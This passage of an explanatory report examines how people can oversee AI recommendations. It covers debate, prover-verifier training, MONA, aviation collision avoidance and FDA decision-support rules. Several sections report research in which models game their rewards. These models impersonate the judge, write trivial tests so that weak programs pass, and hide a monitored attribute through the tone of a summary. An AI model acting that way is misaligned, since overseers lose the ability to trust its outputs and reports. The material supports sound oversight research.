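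The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. People in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, but they were checking a model that had little chance of learning to be right (the last row of the table above). A hospital could create the same conditions by accident. If the electronic record often lacks the finding that would settle whether a patient has sepsis, a system that learns from doctors' approval can still learn what a convincing alert looks like.

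An experiment from August 2026 suggests that the problem doesn't depend on missing information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems it could learn to solve. A smaller model acted as judge, and the reward was the share of its verdicts that accepted the answer. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

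The judge didn't change during training, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial because the solutions it was assessing had changed. Human evaluators might have stopped this particular trick, since a doctor wouldn't fall for a message announcing that she was already convinced. But the experiment confirms that a model that can learn to give correct answers may still switch to answers that only look correct once those score higher.

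### Explanations that please

Under the direct reading, an explanation of an alert's real basis would expose an error that merely looked right. This safeguard can fail if a developer trains the explanations on approval too. If an alert rests on the ward code, the doctor will reject it when given the true explanation but accept it when told "raised lactate", so training on acceptance favours the false explanation.

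In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a proposal to reward an agent for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. He points out that the two parts conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence of what models learn when satisfaction is the only goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test set of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements.

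A model can also hide the basis for its decisions when nobody rewards it for pleasing explanations. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries didn't mention nationality, but the model had learned to signal it through tone, and the decisions still depended on it. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a summary that praised her low debt. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little money to spare.

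A loan officer who read either summary would have thought the decision rested on the applicant's finances. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to make the model hide nationality without pressure from the monitor, because the model hid it in the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it. The researchers detected the influence by changing the applicant's nationality and checking how the decisions changed, a test that doesn't depend on the model's own account. A developer who wants truthful explanations could likewise reward those that help people predict how changing the input would change the output, instead of those that people find satisfying.

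### Training answers to be easy to check

Training can make errors harder to spot, so it might also make them easier to spot. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an output legible if people can follow it well enough to notice any mistakes. They distinguish legibility from explainability, much as this report distinguishes the indirect reading from the direct one. They argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding the model.

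Researchers first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, often a thousandth of its size. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover alternated between two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle began again. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if *z* is a correct solution to problem *x* and 0 if it isn't, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score. The ideal outcome has two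 properties:

- **Completeness:** *c*(*x*, *z*) = *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1 for every solution *z* from the helpful prover.
- **Soundness:** if *c*(*x*, *z*) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0, for every solution *z* from any prover of the same kind.

The doctor's check is complete if she accepts every correct alert, and sound if she accepts no incorrect ones, even from a system trying to mislead her.

Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, although the training used only the small verifier and no human judges. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid some of this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second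 turn the solution into a readable proof.

The method requires knowing the right answers in advance, because it rewards the helpful prover only when the prover is correct. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant change in how accurately people judged its solutions, though that comparison came from a flawed pilot study. A hospital would therefore need confirmed diagnoses to train its sepsis system this way. With those, the system could give the doctor an argument for each alert, written to make any mistakes easy to see. But the training also produces a sneaky prover, whose errors become subtler with each round.

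### Does an opposing adviser help?

A developer without known answers could instead have a second system argue against the first. Researchers call this "debate" and compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate supports the indirect reading because it gives the judge arguments about the answer itself.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Language models with access to the stories argued for the answers, and could show quotations that a program had verified. People chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after hearing a single adviser, compared with 60% without help. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and selecting those most likely to convince a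 judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, as the selection effect predicts, but more accurate when they heard two opposed advisers, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more.

That comparison favours debate because the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time and the judges depended on the advisers for evidence they couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both features. One model proposed its own answer to a coding or logic problem, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, debate cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It didn't help when the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge treated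 the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement over a single independent critique.

Recent studies with human judges find a smaller benefit than Khan and colleagues did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose the correct one of two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it was about 50%. A single adviser may also make people overconfident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, people with mainstream views who stayed wrong gained about twice as much confidence from one adviser as from a debate.

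Debaters can exploit human weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. These tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average debater might shift verdicts less. But training rewards whatever wins, so a debater could learn such tricks without anyone suggesting them.

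Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment. The critic earned a reward when the judge rejected the answer, and at first it won almost every time by writing at great length. When each critique was limited to at most 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that learned from the correct answers, and it didn't collapse afterwards. Debate can therefore slow the selection effect, at least in mathematics. But it needed a rule against persuasion by length, and the researchers expect that without such limits the critic will learn to exploit the judge.

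### What the overseer doesn't know

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more general problem that he calls informed oversight. Suppose a system can infer from old pharmacy records that a patient once reacted badly to an antibiotic, but the doctor's chart doesn't mention it. She would rate that drug 8 out of 10 and the alternative 7. If she knew about the reaction, she would rate the first drug 2. A system that learns to maximise her ratings will recommend the first drug, even though it has the information that makes the drug a bad choice.

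Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* states the condition that the doctor's ratings fail to meet. Let *U*(*y*) be the true value of an action *y* to the overseer and *B*(*y*) the rating she gives it. Maximising *B* is equivalent to maximising *U* only if *B* is an efficient estimate of *U* relative to the system. Roughly, this means that the system cannot predict whether her rating of an action will be too high or too low. If it can, training will push it towards the actions she overrates.

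An overseer can fail this condition even if she is more intelligent than the system. A professor may know far more than a student and still not notice that the student copied his essay from an obscure book, because only the student knows where he got it. The overseer also can't count on the truth to be more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people who had little confidence in their own answers. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth.

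Christiano concludes that the overseer has to find out what information the system has about whether an action is good. This requires less than a full understanding of the system, but in one way more than the direct reading does. The antibiotic recommendation may not depend on the bad reaction, since the doctor's ratings never rewarded the system for taking it into account. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the recommendation could then omit the reaction, which the doctor needs to know about. LessWrong's *informed oversight* describes an attempted solution that also shows the overseer the agent's thought processes, but notes that she would have to understand something about how its mind is built. For that she would have to rely on methods for tracing a model's computation, which are still incomplete.

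The argument is strongest when the doctor's rating is the system's only reward and she has no other way to learn the missing fact. If the developer rewarded the system for patients' recovery instead, the bad reaction would count against the drug even though the doctor didn't know about it. But a system can also learn to manipulate how outcomes are measured, sometimes through a series of steps that each look harmless.

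### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different remedy, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The overseer doesn't have to discover what the system knows. Training instead gives the system no reason to learn plans that she wouldn't understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action *a* at step *i* that maximises all the rewards from that step onwards:

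*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Under MONA, it maximises only

*r*ᴵ(*a*) + *r*ᴬ(*a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. She has to make that estimate from her own understanding, without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the sepsis system first suggests tests, then makes a diagnosis, and earns a reward if the doctor accepts it. Ordinary training would favour tests whose results make the diagnosis easier to accept, including tests that would miss evidence against it. Under MONA, the reward for suggesting a test would depend only on whether the doctor thought the test was worth ordering.

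Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a programming task. A model wrote tests from a problem description, then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for programs that failed properly designed ones. With MONA it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. In the loan experiment, MONA produced decisions that didn't depend on nationality. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, which suggests that approval must not depend on outcomes.

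The drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Similarly, a sepsis system trained with MONA might never learn to recommend treatment for a real but unfamiliar pattern of symptoms, because no doctor would approve the treatment. The experiments don't show how much MONA would reduce performance in a field such as medicine, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

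MONA also doesn't prevent deception in a single step. If one well-written message can persuade the doctor to accept a wrong alert, the system still earns its reward immediately. The wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' story task were of this kind, so MONA wouldn't have removed the incentive to produce them.

### When is it enough to judge the output?

A doctor can safely judge a system's alert without knowing the information behind it if nothing has selected the system's errors for their power to convince her. A system trained on confirmed diagnoses comes close to meeting this condition. It may share some of her blind spots, but training didn't reward it for finding them, so her past success at catching its errors is a fair guide to how well she will catch them in future, as long as patients and working conditions stay much the same.

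Hospitals can select for persuasive alerts without retraining anything. If managers choose suppliers by how often doctors accept their alerts, or switch off the kinds of alert that doctors usually dismiss, the remaining alerts will increasingly be those that look right to doctors. A sepsis system trained only on diagnoses may also pass its output to a language model that writes the message the doctor reads, and that language model has probably been trained on human approval.

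When a reward for persuasion is unavoidable, the check has to work however the machine produced the answer. A certificate does, but a partial check may not, as the students found when wrong programs passed all their tests. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates that must be supplied for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. For the sepsis doctor, both rates could rise if training steered the system towards the patients she finds hardest to judge.

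Planted errors wouldn't reveal such a rise, because the hospital would design them and they might be easier to catch than the system's own errors. The hospital would do better to take a random sample of the alerts that doctors accepted, test those patients with blood cultures, and have specialists who haven't seen the alerts review their cases later.

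## What if there is no time to check, or nobody can?

A blood culture or a specialist's review comes too late for someone who has to act within seconds. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its designers assumed that crews would respond within five seconds, without first consulting air traffic control, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots have no time to find out what a command is based on, and at night or in cloud they usually have no reason of their own to climb rather than descend, so either reading of an explainability requirement would forbid them to obey.

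### How two aircraft agree which way to go

TCAS questions the transponders of nearby aircraft, radios that reply with an identity and an altitude. From the replies it estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

τ = distance between the aircraft / closing speed

Two aircraft that are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots will meet in 36 seconds. TCAS estimates this time, and also the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds remain and gives a command at 35 seconds. Between the warning and the command, the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre.

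According to the TCAS guide on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the computer projects the other aircraft's path, models both a climb and a descent, and generally picks whichever leaves the larger vertical gap. If it picks a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message limiting it to a descent. Usually one computer detects the danger slightly earlier, and the other then takes the opposite direction. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, an identification number, reverses its choice.

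A pilot may therefore be climbing because of her aircraft's identification number. Her best reason to climb is that the other crew has a command to descend, and she has that reason only because of the machine.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace, and a late arrival kept drawing him to a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him. The FAA gives the timing of what followed:

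| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obey. The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb, but the commander replies that the controller "is guiding us down". |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order. |
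| 19 | The controller says the other aircraft is ahead and to the Tupolev's right. It is approaching from the left. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, while the controller is busy with the late arrival. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 5 | The copilot mentions the command to climb again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

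The Tupolev crew had reasons independent of TCAS to descend. A controller with his own radar had told them to, and their aircraft's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS. But the controller didn't know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. His order might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, but it led to the collision because the Boeing also descended. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS.

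A similar collision had nearly happened in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS command to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. At the time, some manuals described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while others required pilots to obey it whatever the controller said. The International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its rules on following TCAS commands from November 2003.

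### When obeying is safer than judging

Pilots can rely on TCAS partly because engineers understand it. People wrote its rules, so other people can inspect and repair them. After version 7.0 entered service, engineers discovered that it could respond badly when two aircraft were climbing or descending together because one pilot had ignored a command. Version 7.1 added rules for this situation, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated the new version for the FAA. The engineers thus did in advance much of what the direct reading requires of the person who acts. A learned model with the same success rate would not have rules they could inspect in this way.

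The designers also limited what TCAS does. It gives no commands below about 1,000 feet, where a descent could be fatal. Pilots may disregard a command if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. And obeying a needless command costs little, since the usual deviation is only 300 to 500 feet. Let *q* be the probability that a command is needed, *L* the expected loss from ignoring a needed command, and *C* the cost of obeying a needless one. Obeying is better when

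*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If *L* is 10,000 times *C*, pilots should obey even if only one command in 5,000 is needed. A leader who receives a missile warning may have almost as little time, but for her *C* is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Even with a clear rule, many pilots don't comply properly. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe and classified only 38% of commands as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew didn't respond adequately or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the command, but crews still flew almost a third incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the air traffic organisation behind the study, couldn't determine directly whether the lapses had made flying less safe. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the commands through the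 autopilot, which makes the response more dependable. The pilot's main job is then to watch for the rare case in which obeying would be dangerous.

### Accuracy before explanation

Even with plenty of time, a doctor may be unable to explain why a treatment works. In 2019 Alex John London argued that accuracy should therefore come before explanation in medicine. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the forces on it and the properties of its materials, but doctors know much less about causes. Buijsman quotes London's examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium, which has stabilised patients' moods for half a century for reasons that remain uncertain.

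Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop it from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, hospitals should test whether a system works and not reject an accurate one because nobody can explain it. He would restrict each system to the exact tasks on which it has passed such tests, and compare it with ordinary care in trials. That restriction would have kept hospitals from using the model with the asthma rule to decide whom to admit, but only if somebody had noticed that this is a different task from predicting deaths under usual care.

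Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribes it, for instance by citing trials that show it relieves pain. Those trials would support the prescription even if no machine had recommended it, so she satisfies the indirect reading. London's examples therefore count against demanding to know how everything works, but not against the indirect reading.

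A trial of the sepsis system would not justify her acting on its recommendation in the same way that an aspirin trial justifies giving aspirin. Everyone in an aspirin trial gets the same drug for a stated condition, whereas the sepsis system produces a new recommendation for each patient, and the trial can show only that these recommendations help on average.

### What counts as reliable?

Some philosophers think an average of the right kind is enough. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. People are justified in believing what they see without knowing how eyes work. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this idea to medical AI under the name "computational reliabilism". They argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors are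 justified in trusting its results.

They also argue that explanations can't remove the need for this kind of trust. If a second program explains the first, a doctor needs some reason to believe the second, and adding a third would raise the same problem. Buijsman answers that some methods need no further explainer. A test that changes one input and records the new output accurately shows part of the model's behaviour, although it may not explain much.

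*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Technical performance is only part of the evidence for it, which also includes sound scientific practice in building and using the algorithm, and scrutiny by other researchers. People trust microscopes for similar reasons. The laws of optics guide their construction, users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can challenge what anyone claims to have seen.

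Durán illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because facial features alone don't justify believing that a person is a criminal.

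This standard would rule out the face classifier but might not rule out the pneumonia models that recognised the hospital, because a chest X-ray is a sound basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Somebody would have to investigate a model's basis, or test it somewhere the shortcut failed, to find out that it was using the wrong part of the image. Computational reliabilism works best if "sound scientific practice" includes that investigation, but then it depends on some of the understanding it was supposed to replace.

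Its supporters don't claim that reliability alone settles what to do. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that other information can override. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, stress that being justified in believing an output differs from being justified in acting on it. A doctor might reasonably believe that a chemotherapy dose would shrink a tumour, but still be wrong to give it to a patient who would rather avoid the side effects.

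### What a record leaves out

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose a hospital has verified 10,000 sepsis alerts and found 9,500 of them right. Pregnant women accounted for 200 of the 10,000 alerts, and half of those 200 were wrong. Among the other 9,800, only 400 were wrong. The overall figure of 95% is correct, but a doctor treating a pregnant woman should use 50%.

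She could look for records of patients even more like hers, but the hospital may have only four alerts for pregnant women with kidney disease, too few to learn anything from. She also has to decide which similarities matter, and for that she needs some idea of what the system bases its alerts on. If the alert depends on the ward code, she should compare patients on the same ward, and pregnancy may be irrelevant.

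A track record may also fail to carry over to new work. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which 758 management consultants used GPT-4. It improved their performance by 40% at inventing products, but made their answers 23% worse on business problems where it missed information about the context. Consultants who were briefly trained to use it did worse on those problems than consultants who were not.

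People may not notice when a reliable machine becomes less accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, also described by Buijsman, a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy fell. Performance dropped most among the people who had trusted the chatbot most while it was accurate.

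For rare disasters, a useful record may not exist at all. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which requires about

*n* = 3 / *f*

cases without a failure. That is 300 cases for a failure rate of 1%, and three million for one in a million. Somebody must also verify the outcome of each case. Engineers can run huge numbers of simulated encounters between aircraft, because they know how aircraft move. Nobody can simulate an adversary's intentions nearly so well, and a system for detecting nuclear attacks has no record of detecting a real one.

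### From approving every case to sampling

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can let a track record gradually replace individual checks. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that the AI evaluates a patient's symptoms without an in-person visit to a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

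Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. So at first a physician judges each case before treatment, roughly as the indirect reading requires, but in the last stage most patients get a prescription that no physician has seen.

Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Sampling can also be slow to detect a change. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, physicians checked 20, and an update made 1% of the prescriptions wrong. Each week, the physicians would have an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one. On average, they would take between five and six weeks to find the first, and by then more than 50 patients would have received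 a wrong prescription.

That may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes with them are mild and easy to reverse. It would be much harder to defend for sepsis, where a patient may die before the weekly review. The record will also have limited value if it contains only physicians' opinions of the prescriptions and not whether the patients' skin improved.

The state has been cautious in its promises. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, relaxes particular rules for the company, and states that it is not an endorsement of the company's AI. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any laws the agreement doesn't waive.

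### Recommendations that no expert can justify

Physicians can judge an acne prescription if they choose to check it. The problem is harder if a machine becomes better than every expert, so that nobody can defend its best recommendations. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to bring their verdicts into line with the machine's.

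The indirect reading would make doctors refuse such recommendations, which would harm some patients. Suppose a system recommends an unfamiliar treatment for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. Specialists find their own reasons for 600 of the right recommendations and 20 of the wrong ones. If the hospital acts only on those, it spares 80 patients the wrong treatment but denies 300 the right one. The rule does more good than harm only if a wrong treatment hurts a patient more than 3.75 times as much as a right one helps. This is unlikely if the treatment is a skin cream, but quite possible if it involves removing an organ.

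A hospital can sometimes lessen this problem by testing the recommendation itself. If the system keeps recommending a drug for patients with a certain combination of blood results, researchers can give the drug to a random half of such patients. If that half does better than the rest, doctors will have a reason to prescribe the drug that doesn't depend on the system, even if nobody knows why it works, as was once the case with aspirin. But researchers must be able to say which patients the recommendation covers. If they can only say "the patients the system picks", the trial is another test of the system's track record.

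A trial also can't help a patient whose case is unlike any other, or who can't wait for the result. His doctor could tell him how often the system has been right and let him decide, and he might sensibly accept if he has no good alternative. But Bjerring and Busch argue that opaque systems make it difficult for doctors and patients to reach decisions together. If a patient with a weak heart asks whether the system took that into account, his doctor may not be able to tell him.

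## Which reading do safety-critical rules adopt?

Legislators and regulators have written rules for several kinds of machine recommendation, but few of these rules distinguish between understanding the machine and justifying the decision. The rules also differ on whether the explanation should go to the person who acts, the person affected or a regulator.

### "Independently review the basis"

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains four criteria that the software has to meet:

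1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

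Software that fails a criterion counts as a device. It can still be sold legally, but FDA may first examine whether it is safe and effective. The fourth criterion therefore helps decide who checks the software's recommendations. If doctors can check them, FDA may not need to review the software.

The criterion combines the two readings. "The basis" suggests the direct reading, because the doctor is supposed to review what the recommendation rests on. "Independently" suggests the indirect reading, as does the aim that she not rely primarily on the software. FDA describes this aim as having professionals rely "on their own judgment".

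Software that applies published rules can easily give users both kinds of understanding. One of FDA's examples of exempt software takes a patient's diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, laboratory results and demographic details, and lists treatments from practice guidelines. A doctor can read the guidelines and see which criteria the patient meets. She then knows what the list is based on and has a medical reason for each treatment, as physicians did with Swartout's program for digitalis.

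With a learned model, a doctor might avoid relying primarily on a recommendation without having reviewed its basis. The sepsis doctor did this when she examined her patient but knew nothing of the ward code. The statute doesn't specify whether software that permits only this kind of check should qualify.

### What developers should disclose

FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January 2026, about three weeks after the previous version. It recommends that developers who want to meet the fourth criterion disclose the following:

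| Subject | What the doctor should get | What it helps her with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, users and patients | Knowing when to use the software at all |
| Inputs | The information the software needs, how to obtain it and why it is relevant | Understanding part of the basis |
| Logic | A plain summary of the approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning | Understanding the system in general |
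| Data | A description of the data behind the software, with relevant subgroups | Judging whether its track record applies to her patients |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely | Judging the track record itself |
| This patient | Relevant facts about the patient, and any missing or unexpected inputs | Finding grounds of her own |

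Most of this describes the software as a whole. A doctor could learn that the sepsis system was a neural network, used the entire patient record and performed well at ten hospitals, and still not know why it flagged the man on the surgical ward.

The FDA also recommends showing doctors "how the logic was applied for the patient", for instance by identifying which guideline criteria the patient's data matched, because it thinks this will help them understand a machine's recommendation. This applies the direct reading to a single output. Developers also can't cite complexity or commercial secrecy as a reason to omit a plain account of their sources. But the FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and a developer can use another approach that lets the doctor review the basis for the machine's recommendation.

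The second criterion would exclude some shortcuts by limiting the inputs. It requires well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks or clinical guidelines, to support the relevance of any information about a patient. No textbook lists a ward code as a sign of sepsis, so a system that openly used one might fail this criterion. Asthma would pass because its relevance to pneumonia is well established, even though the 1990s model went wrong by learning that asthma lowered the risk of death.

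### A mammogram tool that fails

FDA gives the example of a hypothetical program that reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The program doesn't analyse the image. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarised its performance by the number of cancers that later imaging and biopsies detected. The label identifies the program's purpose, users and patients, and doctors have enough time and training to assess the studies.

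FDA nevertheless concludes that a doctor couldn't independently review the basis of the recommendations. She doesn't know which facts the program takes from the record or the radiologist's report, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. She also can't tell whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.

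Suppose the program suggests an extra ultrasound scan for a woman with dense breasts. If the developer listed the inputs, the doctor might notice that they didn't include a lump the woman found last week. If the developer described the data, the doctor might learn that only 2,000 of the 100,000 women had breasts as dense as her patient's, and trust the suggestion less. She still wouldn't know from either disclosure why the program suggested ultrasound for this woman.

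Knowing the key variables behind the recommendation would help the doctor judge whether the scan was justified. If the main one was breast density, she could recall that dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, which would give her an independent reason for the scan. If it was the clinic that had sent the record, she would know to look for a better reason.

FDA doesn't set a test for whether the variables on the screen are the ones that drove the output. A developer might display Shapley values, which can be numerically correct without letting a doctor predict what would change the output. FDA notes that some developers may need to do usability testing, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that the explanation matches how the software produced its output.

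The criterion is much easier to meet with simple software. Another example is a program that uses only the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease. It compares his steps with those of similar patients, warns of days with missing data and lists possible follow-up tests. Because the program has only two inputs, a doctor can see roughly what the list is based on and judge for herself whether the patient is walking less than he should.

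### Why sepsis alerts don't qualify

The sepsis doctor's system would fail, because FDA counts software that raises alarms for life-threatening conditions, such as stroke and sepsis, as a device. One reason is that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, because people can't adequately consider other information.

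The system's use of heart rate could be another obstacle. FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern fails the first criterion. One of FDA's examples is a program that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart-rate readings. A model that detected the slow overnight rise in the man's heart rate would therefore be a device, even though that rise was an excellent reason to treat him.

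Other software for the same patient might go unregulated. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that recommends a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Nor does it intend to enforce them against software that predicts heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

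Between those cases, developers have to guess. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical". It also reports that FDA now treats urgency as a reason for failing the fourth criterion instead of the third. This makes more sense, because software can still support a doctor when a decision is urgent, but the doctor can't check the software.

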